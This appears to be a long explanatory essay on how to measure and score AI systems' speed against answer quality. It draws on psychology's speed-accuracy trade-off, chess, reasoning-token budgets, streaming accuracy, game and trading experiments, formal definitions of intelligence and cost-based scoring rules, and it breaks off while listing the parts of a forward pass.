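The method comes from experimental psychology. People who hurry make more mistakes, so a group with short reaction times may think faster or may just be less careful. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter can make participants answer when a tone sounds and vary the delay before the tone. Accuracy typically stays at chance for a moment, rises steeply and then levels off. The psychologist Wayne Wickelgren described this shape in a 1977 review with an equation of the following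 form:

accuracy = λ × (1 − e^(−β(t − δ)))

Accuracy is on a scale where zero means guessing, and t is the time allowed. δ is the time before accuracy rises above chance, β sets how quickly it then rises, and λ is the ceiling. Suppose AI system A starts getting problems right after one second, improves quickly (β = 0.5) and levels off at 70%. System B starts after five seconds and improves slowly (β = 0.1), but levels off at 90%:

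| Time limit | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 69% | 35% |
| 20 seconds | 70% | 70% |
| 60 seconds | 70% | 90% |

A looks twice as good as B with a ten-second limit, but B is clearly better with a one-minute limit. Curves that cross like this are common. In METR's RE-Bench, for example, AI agents were ahead of human experts with two hours per task but well behind with 32 hours.

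To measure a curve for an AI system, the tester keeps the tasks, tools and hardware the same and changes only the budget. The tester runs every task several times at each budget, then plots the success rate against the time the system took, including time spent on failures. A budget in tokens is easier to reproduce than one in seconds because the load on the machine does not affect it. But a curve plotted against tokens does not show the effect of faster hardware, which moves a curve plotted against seconds to the left.

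Results also depend on how the tester enforces the time limit. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, tried to make the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 faster by cutting off its reasoning at a fixed number of tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, R1 scored 0.01 in their games, while DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first, scored 0.39. R1 usually had no usable answer when it was cut off. A curve measured this way can make a model look much worse under time pressure than it would be if it were trained to reason briefly.

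### Thinking time in chess

Chess has one of the best-known exchange rates between time and quality. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated d points above an opponent expects this share of the available points:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A common rule of thumb is that a chess program gains 50 to 70 rating points each time its thinking time doubles. With a gain of 60 points, a program would score about 59% against a copy of itself that had half as much time. The gain tends to shrink as programs get stronger, partly because more games end in draws.

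In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, running on a supercomputer, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. According to an unsourced comment on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, programs on ordinary computers were then rated 2,400 to 2,500 points. Kasparov's rating was about 2,800. A program rated 350 points below him would score 12% against him on average at normal time limits.

By the rule of thumb, closing a gap of 350 points takes five to seven doublings, or 32 to 128 times as much computation. Deep Blue got this extra computation from more hardware instead of more time. The match allowed an average of three minutes per move, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 1.5 to 6.5 hours per move. The true figure may be higher, since the estimate assumes that each doubling helps as much as the last.

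People can also gain from more time. Another participant in the same discussion thought correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, might be the one format where experts using chess programs would still beat the programs alone. Nobody had tested this.

### Longer reasoning in language models

A language model can spend more time on a problem by writing more reasoning tokens, and the first second or so can be worth a lot. Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, gave models decisions such as whether a call centre's recorder should pause because a customer is reading out card details. Ignoring time, they found:

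| Model | Correct without reasoning | Correct at low effort | Extra time at low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5% | 89.9% | 1.13 s |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.9% | 95.8% | 0.77 s |

Luna's accuracy rose by about 46 percentage points with a second of reasoning, and Terra's rose by 14 with three quarters of a second. Terra had less room to improve because it was already right most of the time. Choosing the better model could also save time, since Terra without reasoning answered about a second sooner than Luna with reasoning and was only eight points less accurate.

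Further gains take more time. Responses from GPT-6 Astra took a long time at its highest effort setting, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that every setting was on the Pareto frontier of test score against output tokens, so each higher setting scored better than the one below it.

Two models can also reach the same quality with very different numbers of output tokens. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' main set of tests, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable used 78,000.

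Shorter runs may have hurt Astra's results elsewhere. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of office work, Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and its rating was about 45 Elo points lower. By the Elo formula, its work would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol's. But on AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects, Astra's rating was about 90 points higher than Sol's.

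More reasoning can save time. Aggarwal and colleagues found this with Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which wasted fewer steps at medium reasoning effort than at low.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic problems. They tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

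A likely explanation is that reasoning works with whatever the model has already taken from the image. If the model mistakes a steaming mug for a cold one, another minute of counting gives the same wrong total. The findings of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) fit this explanation. It sorted 8,573 failures on visual tasks by cause and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring things the image does not directly show, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. A model with a tool for enlarging parts of an image might make better use of extra time, because it could look again.

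### Repeated attempts

Another way to use a larger budget is to attempt the problem several times. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, four independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one correct answer. Running the attempts in parallel takes only as long as the slowest one, so it mainly requires more hardware. The essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* speculates that ten copies of a small, fast model could match a model about ten times larger if something picked the best result.

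Picking the best result is often the hard part. A programmer can run tests on four versions of a program, but someone who asks a model four times how many mugs are steaming may get two different answers and have no way to choose between them. If each attempt is independent and has probability p of being correct, the chance that all k attempts are correct is p^k, which is 13% for four attempts when p is 60%.

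Kelly and colleagues grouped their prompts into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try and got at least one success in every family. When the models had to be right every time, their average fell to 85.8%. A user with a perfect checker could therefore remove nearly all of the errors by sampling repeatedly, but a user without one would still face the inconsistency.

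The formula also overstates the gain when attempts fail for the same reason. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* found that when at least five models failed a visual task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. Asking several different models then helps much less than it would if their failures were independent.

### Scoring an answer when it arrives

The problems discussed so far stay the same while the system works on them, but traffic keeps moving. If a driver-assistance system takes a fifth of a second to find a car in a camera image, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour has moved 2.8 metres by the time the system reports its position. An ordinary accuracy test still counts the answer as correct because it compares the answer with the old image.

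Li, Wang and Ramanan proposed a different score, streaming accuracy, in *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020). At every moment, it compares the system's latest completed answer with what is true at that moment. An accurate but slow system loses points because it reports, for example, where a car used to be. It can recover some of those points by predicting where the car will be when the answer is ready.

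Lin and Wang applied the same idea to the language models in their decision test. An application keeps acting on the model's last answer until a newer one arrives, so they measured the share of time during which the current decision was correct. If errors are unrelated to timing and the delay is shorter than any period between changes, this share is approximately:

U × (1 − K × L ÷ T)

U is the model's accuracy when time does not count. K is the number of periods that each have one right decision, L is the delay in seconds before each answer takes effect, and T is the total time. The decision in effect is outdated for the first L seconds of each new period, or K × L seconds in total.

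Suppose there are 20 such periods in two minutes. A model with 90% accuracy and a one-second delay is right for 0.9 × (1 − 20 ÷ 120), or 75% of the time. A model with 70% accuracy and a delay of 0.2 seconds is right for 68%. If events happen twice as fast, so that the same 20 periods fit into one minute, the slower model drops to 60% and the faster one only to 65%, which makes the faster model the better choice.

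The real models showed the same pattern. Lin and Wang built eight scenarios, including assembly-line instructions and voice control for presentations, and calculated scores for new information arriving at intervals from half a second to eight seconds. The last column averages over that range:

| Model | Typical response time | Accuracy ignoring time | Share of time correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, a commercial decision model | 0.23 s | 62.4% | 58.5% |
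| GPT-5.6 Terra (no reasoning) | about 1.4 s | 81.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (low) | 2.13 s | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 2.35 s | 99.9% | 49.5% |

Among these four models, the more accurate a model was without time pressure, the worse it did under time pressure. Astra almost never made a mistake, but its decisions were out of date almost half the time. Speed alone was not enough, though, since Luna without reasoning answered in about 1.3 seconds but was right only 30.9% of the time.

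The models' ranking depends heavily on the time between updates. At eight seconds, Astra was right 87.5% of the time and Jev 61.6%. Jev's overall lead came from the shortest intervals. If the average starts at one-second intervals instead of half-second ones, Astra and both versions of Terra rank ahead of Jev. The scenarios were synthetic, and the models' decisions did not affect what happened next, whereas in a real call centre they would.

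A slow model can help a fast one by correcting its answers. The best result, 69.5%, came from having Astra correct Perplexity Decider, a fast model that scored 63.4% alone. However, this method needs a rule that stops older answers from replacing newer ones. With updates every second, Jev was right 56.7% of the time alone, but only 49.4% of the time when Terra's late corrections could replace its newer answers. Lin and Wang calculated the combined results from separate recordings, so they do not include any slowdown from running two models at once.

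### Trading and fighting games

A model can also be too fast if it gains speed by losing quality. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They sped the models up by storing a growing share of the layers in 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers, starting with the layers where this did the least damage.

One of their tests was the fighting game Street Fighter, which keeps running while the models choose their moves. A 3-billion-parameter model played 40 matches at each setting against a slower, 16-bit version of itself:

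| Share of layers at 4 bits | Response time | Matches won |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 222 ms | 29 of 40 |
| 20% | 207 ms | 31 of 40 |
| 30% | 200 ms | 32 of 40 |
| 40% | 192 ms | 25 of 40 |
| 60% | 178 ms | 5 of 40 |
| 80% | 153 ms | 0 of 40 |

Forty matches are too few to separate the first three results, so the exact peak is uncertain, but the sharp drop further down is clear. The game accepts only about five actions per second, so a response time below 200 milliseconds brings no benefit to offset the damage to the model.

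The other test was a trading simulation. Models saw market data every second, and when an opportunity appeared, the simulated exchange gave better prices to faster models. The largest model earned 23.1% in a day with a response time of 801 milliseconds and 26.5% at 713. At 623 milliseconds its gain fell to 12.9%, and at 558 it earned nothing because the compression had ruined the model. A 7-billion-parameter model answered in 386 milliseconds and lost 7.3%.

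The trading results come from two stocks on a single day, 5 August 2024, and the experiment's price rule was designed to reward fast answers. They are good evidence that the best setting can lie between the fastest and the most accurate, though a different price rule would change which setting is best. The results are hard to generalize to real high-frequency trading, where firms compete over far smaller fractions of a second than any of these models needed to answer.

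### Combining quick reactions with planning

Wen and colleagues tested agents in games that advance after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the agent has chosen a move. If it hasn't, it makes a default move, such as continuing in the same direction. In Freeway the agent crosses a road between moving cars, in Snake it collects food that soon disappears, and in Overcooked it shares a kitchen with a partner who keeps acting while it decides. The team averaged results over 32 runs for each setting.

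The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1 and reasoned for as long as it needed. It scored 0.92 when the environment updated every 32,000 tokens but only 0.05 when it updated every 4,000. In one game of Snake, it planned a route from a position the snake had already left and hit a wall. The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3 and always answered in time, so the pace hardly affected it. But its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones because it went for the nearest reward and walked into traps.

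The team then ran both models together. One planned continuously, while the other read the unfinished plan shortly before each deadline and chose a move based on the latest position. The combined agent scored 0.58 at the fastest pace and 0.50 on the hardest games, far better than either model alone. It also generated more tokens in the same period, so part of the gain may come from extra computation.

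Tests with a real clock gave the same order in all three games, but the clock was very slow. DeepSeek's service generated about 21 tokens per second, so the team advanced each game one step every six minutes to give the models about 8,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens per second, the same reasoning would take eight seconds, which is still too slow for traffic but fast enough for many other jobs. How much a model has to simplify its reasoning therefore depends on the hardware it runs on.

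### AlphaStar's speed limits

A faster player can look like a cleverer one. In an example from *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, a robot with a high-speed camera wins every round of rock-paper-scissors without having to predict what its opponent will do, because it sees the opponent's hand before it finishes its own move.

A less obvious version of this problem occurs in StarCraft II, where players build armies and command them in real time. A player who steers every unit separately during a fight can beat a larger or better-chosen army. According to the essay, programs such as DeepMind's AlphaStar are immediately superhuman at this fine control and can win largely because of it, so researchers limit their speed.

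Setting a fair speed limit is difficult. When AlphaStar beat two professionals in ten straight games, which DeepMind published in January 2019, it averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either opponent. But an average over a whole game doesn't show how fast a player acts in the few seconds that decide a battle. One of AlphaStar's limits was 600 actions per minute measured over five seconds, so it could have taken all 50 actions allowed in that period within one second. Human professionals' action counts also include many repeated clicks that have no effect.

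DeepMind limited the version of AlphaStar that reached StarCraft II's top league in 2019 to 22 separate actions in any five seconds. This limit made its results better evidence of strategic skill, although AlphaStar could still click more precisely than a person.

A tester could measure how much of a program's success comes from speed by plotting its win rate under several action limits. If a program wins 95% of its games at 600 actions per minute but only 40% at 200, its plans alone are not good enough to beat the same opponents. Outside games, nobody would have to slow such a system down, so its advantage would be real even if its strategy was ordinary.

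### Language models driving a humanoid robot

A simulation can pause while the model thinks, even in robotics, which seems to be the clearest case of a world that keeps changing in the meantime. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, on ten tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted ten new scenes.

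GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. Across 90 attempts, the models got only five dishes into a dishwasher, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Readers cannot tell from these scores alone whether the simulation paused while the models thought. The success criteria concern the result, not the time it took. In the piano task, for example, the last keys pressed must match the melody, which a robot could achieve at any tempo.

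For other tasks, a pause would make a large difference. In one, the robot must pour water from a kettle through a coffee dripper and spill no more than 5%. If the simulation stops while the model reasons, the model can take a minute mid-pour without spilling any water. If the simulation keeps running, the water keeps flowing, and the model has to respond quickly or write a program in advance that tips the kettle back in time. The 61 successes are therefore good evidence that Astra can work out what the robot should do, but not that it can do so at the speed a physical kitchen would require.

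## Whether to score speed separately from quality

A robot may work out the right way to pour water but still spill it because it acts too slowly. A tester could score its plans and its speed separately, or give it one score for how much water ends up in the cup. People disagree about which is better, partly because some use "speed" to mean the rate at which a system carries out steps, while others mean the time it takes to finish a job, which also depends on how well it chooses the steps.

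### Arguments for separate scores

A model's speed can change while the quality of its answers stays the same. The imaginary machine described earlier gave each user 50 tokens per second when 64 people shared it and 150 when eight did, with the same model and equally good answers. If one score combined speed and quality, the model would look more capable whenever fewer people were using the machine.

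For some jobs, running a model faster would make it more capable. If a user needs an answer within a minute, a model that runs three times as fast can reason for about three times as long, and longer reasoning often gives better answers. But this gain depends on the model, its hardware and its load, so a tester who counts it has to name all three.

Another argument concerns the units. Seconds have a true zero, so their ratios mean something: ten seconds is half of 20 on any task. A benchmark score of 80% does not mean twice the ability of 40%, because the percentages depend on which questions the test includes. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Models P and Q both solve all the easy ones, but P solves only ten of the hard ones and Q solves 30. P takes 10 seconds per question and Q takes 20:

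| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the whole test | 60% | 80% |
| Score on the hard half | 20% | 60% |
| Percentage points per second, whole test | 6 | 4 |
| Percentage points per second, hard half | 2 | 3 |

Removing questions that models P and Q both always get right reverses their ranking by points per second, even though we learn nothing new about either model. If we score accuracy and speed separately, Q ranks higher on accuracy and P ranks higher on speed in both versions of the test.

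This objection is weaker when the test is a fair sample of the work a company needs done. The number of jobs completed correctly also has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one system completed twice as many as another. The company can sensibly combine that number with time, but the result would not measure general ability.

The best-known argument for scoring speed and quality separately comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge called a mind that merely thinks faster than people "weakly superhuman" and thought that a "strongly" superhuman mind would differ in some deeper way. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He still took speed seriously, and expected that a human-like mind thinking a million times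 faster than its captors could talk its way out of confinement.

Psychologists also separate tests of speed from tests of potential, and they put intelligence tests in the second group, according to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, who proposed an intelligence test for machines, people and animals in 2010. They do this because weak reasoners seem unable to solve many hard problems even with unlimited time. But most IQ tests have a time limit, so speed still affects the results.

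How far the dog example applies to AI depends on whether a system never succeeds at a task or only rarely does. If one-minute attempts succeed once in a million tries, the expected time to a success is about two years, and a system 1,000 times as fast would need about 17 hours. If the chance is zero, speed doesn't help. Most people would put a dog's chance of proving a theorem at zero, but it is hard to tell whether an AI system's chance at a task is zero or just very low. GPT-6 Astra failed all five tries at six of 50 computer tasks, but a system with a 10% chance of success on each try would also fail five times in a row 59% of the time.

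### Arguments against separating them

A person with enough paper and time could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, and so could eventually compute anything a brilliant machine can. On one view, this means that what people call the quality of a mind is only its speed on hard problems.

One reply is that people make mistakes. Someone who makes an error once every 1,000 steps has about one chance in 22,000 of completing 10,000 steps without one. But the person could repeat and check each step, which only takes more time.

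A better reply is that the person also has to know which program to run. Someone in 1900 could have carried out the steps of a modern chess program by hand, but nobody then knew what the steps were. In theory, speed could replace quality here, because the person could try every possible program, shortest first, until one gave a correct answer. That requires a way to recognize correct answers, and no real machine could be fast enough, because the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length. There are about 10⁹⁰ possible programs of 300 bits, which is only about 38 characters of text. A computer that tried 10¹⁸ of them per second would need about 10⁷² seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

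Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue for counting time by pointing to exhaustive search. If time does not matter, a program that tries every possibility can count as highly intelligent, and building an intelligent machine looks much easier than it is.

Speed and quality also affect results differently. A chip that runs twice as fast roughly halves the computing time of every task, while a better method can greatly shorten one task and leave the others unchanged. For example, sorting a million names by comparing each with every other takes about a trillion comparisons, while a good sorting method needs about 20 million. This makes sorting about 50,000 times faster but doesn't speed up translation.

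*Intermediate Superintelligence* argues that speed and quality are also hard to separate because better thinkers find solutions that take fewer steps. If a programmer's plan has twice as many steps as necessary and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. The essay illustrates this with a well-known puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride toward each other, each at 10 miles per hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet. The problem is to find how far the fly travels.

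One solution is to sum the infinite series of the fly's trips, which are 12 miles, 2.4 miles, 0.48 miles and so on, to get 15 miles. It is much easier to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, in which the fly covers 15 miles. According to a popular story, the mathematician John von Neumann gave the answer immediately. When the questioner assumed he knew the trick, von Neumann said he had summed the series.

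A stopwatch could not have revealed whether von Neumann had taken the short route or the long one very quickly. With an AI system, a tester can usually find out by counting the steps or tokens:

time to finish = number of steps × average time per step

The average time per step depends mostly on the hardware and the size of the model, while the number of steps depends largely on how well the system plans. A tester can therefore separate tokens per second from quality fairly cleanly. Time to completion is harder to separate, because a system that plans well finishes sooner even on slow hardware.

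Erdil also argues that speed means little unless the difficulty of the work is fixed. The reasoning people use to conclude that GPT-4 thinks faster than humans also implies that a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. A system that does one narrow task can do it extremely fast, and systems tend to slow down as they become more general.

A participant in the same discussion suggested comparing two systems on the hardest kinds of task that both can do. By this method, a calculator is faster than a language model at arithmetic and has no speed score for drafting a contract. This works, but the result can change with the difficulty of the task. A chess program that has to search many moves might be faster than a person in easy positions and slower in hard ones. A speed score therefore needs a stated level of difficulty and quality, even if it is reported separately from the quality score.

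### Time in formal definitions of intelligence

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter left time out of the definition of machine intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In their setup, an agent takes turns with an environment, which can be any game or problem. On each turn the agent receives an observation and a reward, then chooses an action. Its intelligence is:

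Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and V is at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate, and simpler ones count for more. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about one millionth. No program can calculate K for every environment, so the formula is a definition rather than a practical test.

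The formula counts turns instead of seconds. An agent can score higher by learning the rules of a game in fewer turns, but thinking for a century before each move doesn't lower its score. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, could not run on any computer.

Other definitions include time. Ray Kurzweil, for example, defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter consider such additions either superfluous or wrong. They argue that if every real machine has limited resources, a definition doesn't need to mention them. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to say that machines built with it were not intelligent. Legg and Hutter also point out that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

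The rat example is a better argument about brain size than about time. If the rat took 1,000 years to solve a problem that a person solves in an hour, many people would hesitate to call them equally intelligent. The claim that time limits are superfluous also fails if the environment waits for the agent, because then even a very slow agent loses nothing by being slow. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that the environment could instead keep running and treat each missed turn as "no action". The formula would then account for speed without being changed, but someone would have to decide whether a turn lasts a nanosecond, a second or 1,000 years.

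Adding a clock causes other problems, which Hernández-Orallo (2009), in *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, illustrates with students who have half an hour to do as many exercises as they can:

| Student | Exercises attempted | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| 2 | 42 | 18 | 43% |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 4, who guesses | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |

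The guesser has the most correct answers, and the student who attempted only five exercises has the highest share correct. A compromise is to multiply the share correct by the square root of the number of attempts, which puts the guesser last. But a guesser who was right only once in 1,000 tries could come first by attempting about eight million exercises. Any formula whose score keeps rising with speed has this weakness, and Hernández-Orallo concludes that no formula suits every task.

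Penalties for wrong answers can solve part of the problem, because guessing faster does not help if random actions earn zero on average. However, an agent could guess until it got lucky and then stop. When every reward is either 1 or −1, a good stopping rule raises the guesser's average reward from zero to 0.58. To prevent this, Hernández-Orallo proposes counting fewer of an agent's actions the longer it does nothing. If an agent takes ten actions in the first minute and then stops, only one of them counts after ten minutes, and soon none do.

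The test that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed in 2010 builds on these ideas. They call it an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more reliable as the test goes on:

1. The test starts with a very simple environment and a time limit of one microsecond.
2. The agent acts until the time runs out, and the tester records its average reward, from −1 to 1.
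3. The next environment is more complex if the reward was positive and simpler if it was negative. The time limit grows by half.
4. The final score is the average reward over all the rounds.

Someone who needs a second to press a button would score zero in the first 35 rounds, which together last about three seconds. A half-hour test has about 50 rounds, so 70% of that person's scores would be zeros. A 24-hour test has about 60 rounds, so 58% would still be zeros. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that speed matters less in longer tests, but by this calculation its influence declines very slowly.

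They also describe a version that limits the number of actions instead of the time. Two agents that behave identically except for speed would score the same on it, while the faster one should do better on the timed version. Giving an agent both tests could therefore show how much its speed contributes to its timed score.

*On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concludes that the first prototype of the test did not measure intelligence properly. That is a reason to distrust the prototype's scores, but it does not settle whether a definition of intelligence should include time.

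Later definitions tie intelligence more closely to the machine that runs the agent. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, treat the agent as part of its environment, which runs the agent's computations and limits its time and memory. Gavane (2014) includes the amount of computation an agent needs in the measure of its intelligence, and finds that intelligence depends on how much the agent can process in parallel. An agent could score higher on a measure like this by getting more processors, while new hardware makes no difference to Legg and Hutter's measure unless it changes what the agent does.

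### Scoring rules compared

People who compare AI systems can choose a scoring rule without settling what intelligence is, but the choice can decide which system wins. Suppose system A is right 90% of the time and takes 60 seconds per answer, while system B is right 75% of the time and takes 10 seconds:

| Scoring rule | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate columns | 90%, 60 s | 75%, 10 s | None |
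| Correct within 30 seconds | 0% | 75% | B |
| Fastest with at least 85% correct | 60 s | Does not qualify | A |
| Pareto frontier | On it | On it | None |
| Inverse efficiency score | 67 s | 13 s | B |
| Average time if each error costs 600 seconds | 120 s | 160 s | A |

Reporting accuracy and time in separate columns keeps all the information and lets readers decide how much each matters. The columns can still mislead if the accuracy comes from a system's slowest setting and the time from its fastest, so both figures should come from the same runs.

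**A fixed deadline** suits work that has a real deadline. With a 30-second limit B wins, and with a limit just over 60 seconds A leads by 90% to 75%. But if something can detect wrong answers immediately, B can use the spare time to try again. It can make six attempts in a minute, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.25⁶, or 99.98%.

**Time to a fixed quality** avoids the calculator problem, because a system that cannot do the work gets no speed score. The result depends on the chosen standard, and lowering it from 85% to 70% makes B the winner. Like the accuracy floors in MLPerf Inference, this method also gives no credit for exceeding the standard.

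A Pareto frontier removes only the clearly worse systems. A system that was right 70% of the time and took 20 seconds would drop out because B is both faster and more accurate. The frontier cannot rank A against B, so the buyer still has to choose between them.

**Single scores** do produce a ranking. Psychologists have used several, and the oldest is the inverse efficiency score:

inverse efficiency score = average time for correct answers ÷ share of answers that are correct

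In an example from Vandierendonck's *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures* (2021), someone who takes 900 milliseconds and is right 90% of the time scores 1,000 milliseconds, where a lower score is better.

For A and B, this gives 60 ÷ 0.9, or 67 seconds, and 10 ÷ 0.75, or 13 seconds. These are also the expected times to a correct answer with independent retries, if wrong answers take as long as right ones and detecting an error takes no time. The score therefore adds the time of one more attempt for each error, which is 60 seconds for A and 10 for B. *Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching* calls the score seemingly arbitrary because it is unclear whether speed and accuracy influence it equally. The score is less arbitrary for an AI system that can keep trying until a program passes its tests, because each error then does add the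 time of one more attempt.

The score can also favour guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss that takes 0.1 seconds is right half the time and scores 0.2 seconds. A careful person who takes one second and is right 95% of the time scores 1.05 seconds, about five times worse. Vandierendonck notes that James Townsend and F. Gregory Ashby, who introduced the score, warned against using it when people might be trading accuracy for speed.

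*Same same but different* (Liesefeld and Janczyk, 2022) recommends a newer alternative, the balanced integration score, for comparing groups that differ in how careful they are. It measures how many standard deviations each participant is above or below the group's average accuracy and average time, then subtracts the time figure from the accuracy figure. This gives speed and accuracy equal weight, but each score depends on who else is in the group. A and B would tie if they were the only systems scored. Adding a third system that is right 75% of the time and takes ten minutes would put A ahead, while instead adding one that is right 30% of the time and takes a minute would put B ahead.

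Vandierendonck tested five scores that combine speed and accuracy in four sets of simulations. A good score should not change when someone merely becomes more careful or more hasty. In one set, where the gain in speed exactly offset the loss in accuracy, two of the scores, including the balanced one, stayed the same. Every score changed in the other three sets, which used psychological models of how people trade speed for accuracy.

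### The price of an error

A single score is easier to justify if its weights come from the job. Suppose a person has to repair each wrong answer, which takes c seconds, and a second of waiting costs as much as a second of repair. The average times per answer are:

system A: 60 + 0.10 × c

system B: 10 + 0.25 × c

If c is 600 seconds, A takes 120 seconds and B takes 160, so A wins even though it is six times slower at answering. B saves 50 seconds per answer but makes 15 more errors per 100 answers, so the two are equal when c is 50 ÷ 0.15, or about 333 seconds. B wins only if the average repair takes less time than that, so a buyer needs to know whether repairs take more or less than 333 seconds, but not exactly how long they take.

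The break-even point falls if the user can do something else while the system works. If a second of waiting counts only a tenth as much as a second of repair, A is the better choice whenever repairs take more than about 33 seconds.

The time spent checking answers can also change which system is faster when both retry after wrong answers. If checking each answer takes v seconds, the expected time to a correct one is (60 + v) ÷ 0.9 for A and (10 + v) ÷ 0.75 for B. B is faster if checking takes less than four minutes, and A is faster if it takes longer. An automatic test of a computer program may take seconds, while checking a legal argument could take an hour.

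Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, apply the same idea to language models, with all costs in dollars:

average cost = running cost + price of latency × time + price of an error × error rate

They also allow a price for questions the system declines to answer. They suggest that a hospital using AI to write medical notes might price an error above $100 and a minute of waiting at $1. If running costs are equal, A then costs at least $11 per note and B at least $25. For an online shop's search engine, they suggest about $1 per error, which makes B cheaper as soon as a second of waiting costs the shop more than a third of a cent in lost sales.

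Zellinger and Thomson tested six models on difficult mathematics problems. When waiting cost nothing, models that reason before answering were the better choice if an error cost more than one cent. That threshold rose to $10 when waiting cost $10 per minute. These thresholds are out of date because the models are old, but they show how strongly the choice can depend on the cost of waiting.

Prices can be hard to estimate. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson multiply an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by a chance of roughly one in 1,500 that an error leads to a lawsuit, which gives $333 per error. This leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so it is closer to the doctor's expected liability than to the harm to patients. When prices are uncertain, Zellinger and Thomson recommend comparing models at a range of prices, because the same model is often best across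 a wide range.

They also prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, trying every possible set of prices recovers the whole Pareto frontier. Those conditions do not always hold. Suppose a system C is right 80% of the time in 40 seconds. It is on the frontier because it is faster than A and more accurate than B. But at the break-even repair time of 333 seconds, C averages 107 seconds, while A and B both average 93. B beats C when repairs are shorter, and A beats C when they are longer, so a buyer who used only a price formula would never choose C. Yet C is the best choice under a 45-second deadline with no retries, where it is right 80% of the time.

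### Which rule fits which purpose

For a public leaderboard, the best choice is to report speed and quality in separate columns, measured on the same runs, because readers have very different deadlines and face different consequences of errors. A Pareto frontier can then remove systems that are both slower and lower in quality than another system. A single ranking would impose the same trade-off between speed and quality on every reader.

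A fixed deadline suits call-centre work and any other job in which a late answer is worthless. If the situation keeps changing, as in traffic, a better measure is the share of time during which the system's current answer is correct.

Measuring how long a system takes to reach a fixed quality is useful for comparing it with people and for making purchases that have a minimum standard. It also works for judging new hardware or serving software, where the buyer wants the same answers sooner.

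Expected time to a correct answer is the right measure when answers can be checked quickly and reliably and repeated attempts don't all fail for the same reason. If checking is slow or can miss errors, the buyer should also estimate how much money errors cost. A company that drafts contracts might find a slower system cheaper because it makes fewer errors, even if the company's lawyers spend most of the day waiting for it.

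Measuring speed and quality separately, with hardware and load held constant, is more useful for research on whether models are becoming more intelligent. Otherwise, a faster chip could look like a better model. If the question is instead how much AI systems can accomplish in a week, a faster chip increases that amount, so the score should include its effect.

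## What limits speed and what more speed costs

How much a faster chip adds to the work an AI system can do depends on where the time goes in each forward pass.

### The four parts of a forward pass

Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* divides the duration of a pass into four parts:

- **Arithmetic** is the multiplying and adding, about two operations per parameter for each token.
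- **Memory reads** bring the model's parameters from memory to the processor.
- **Data transfer** between chips takes longer when there is more data to send.
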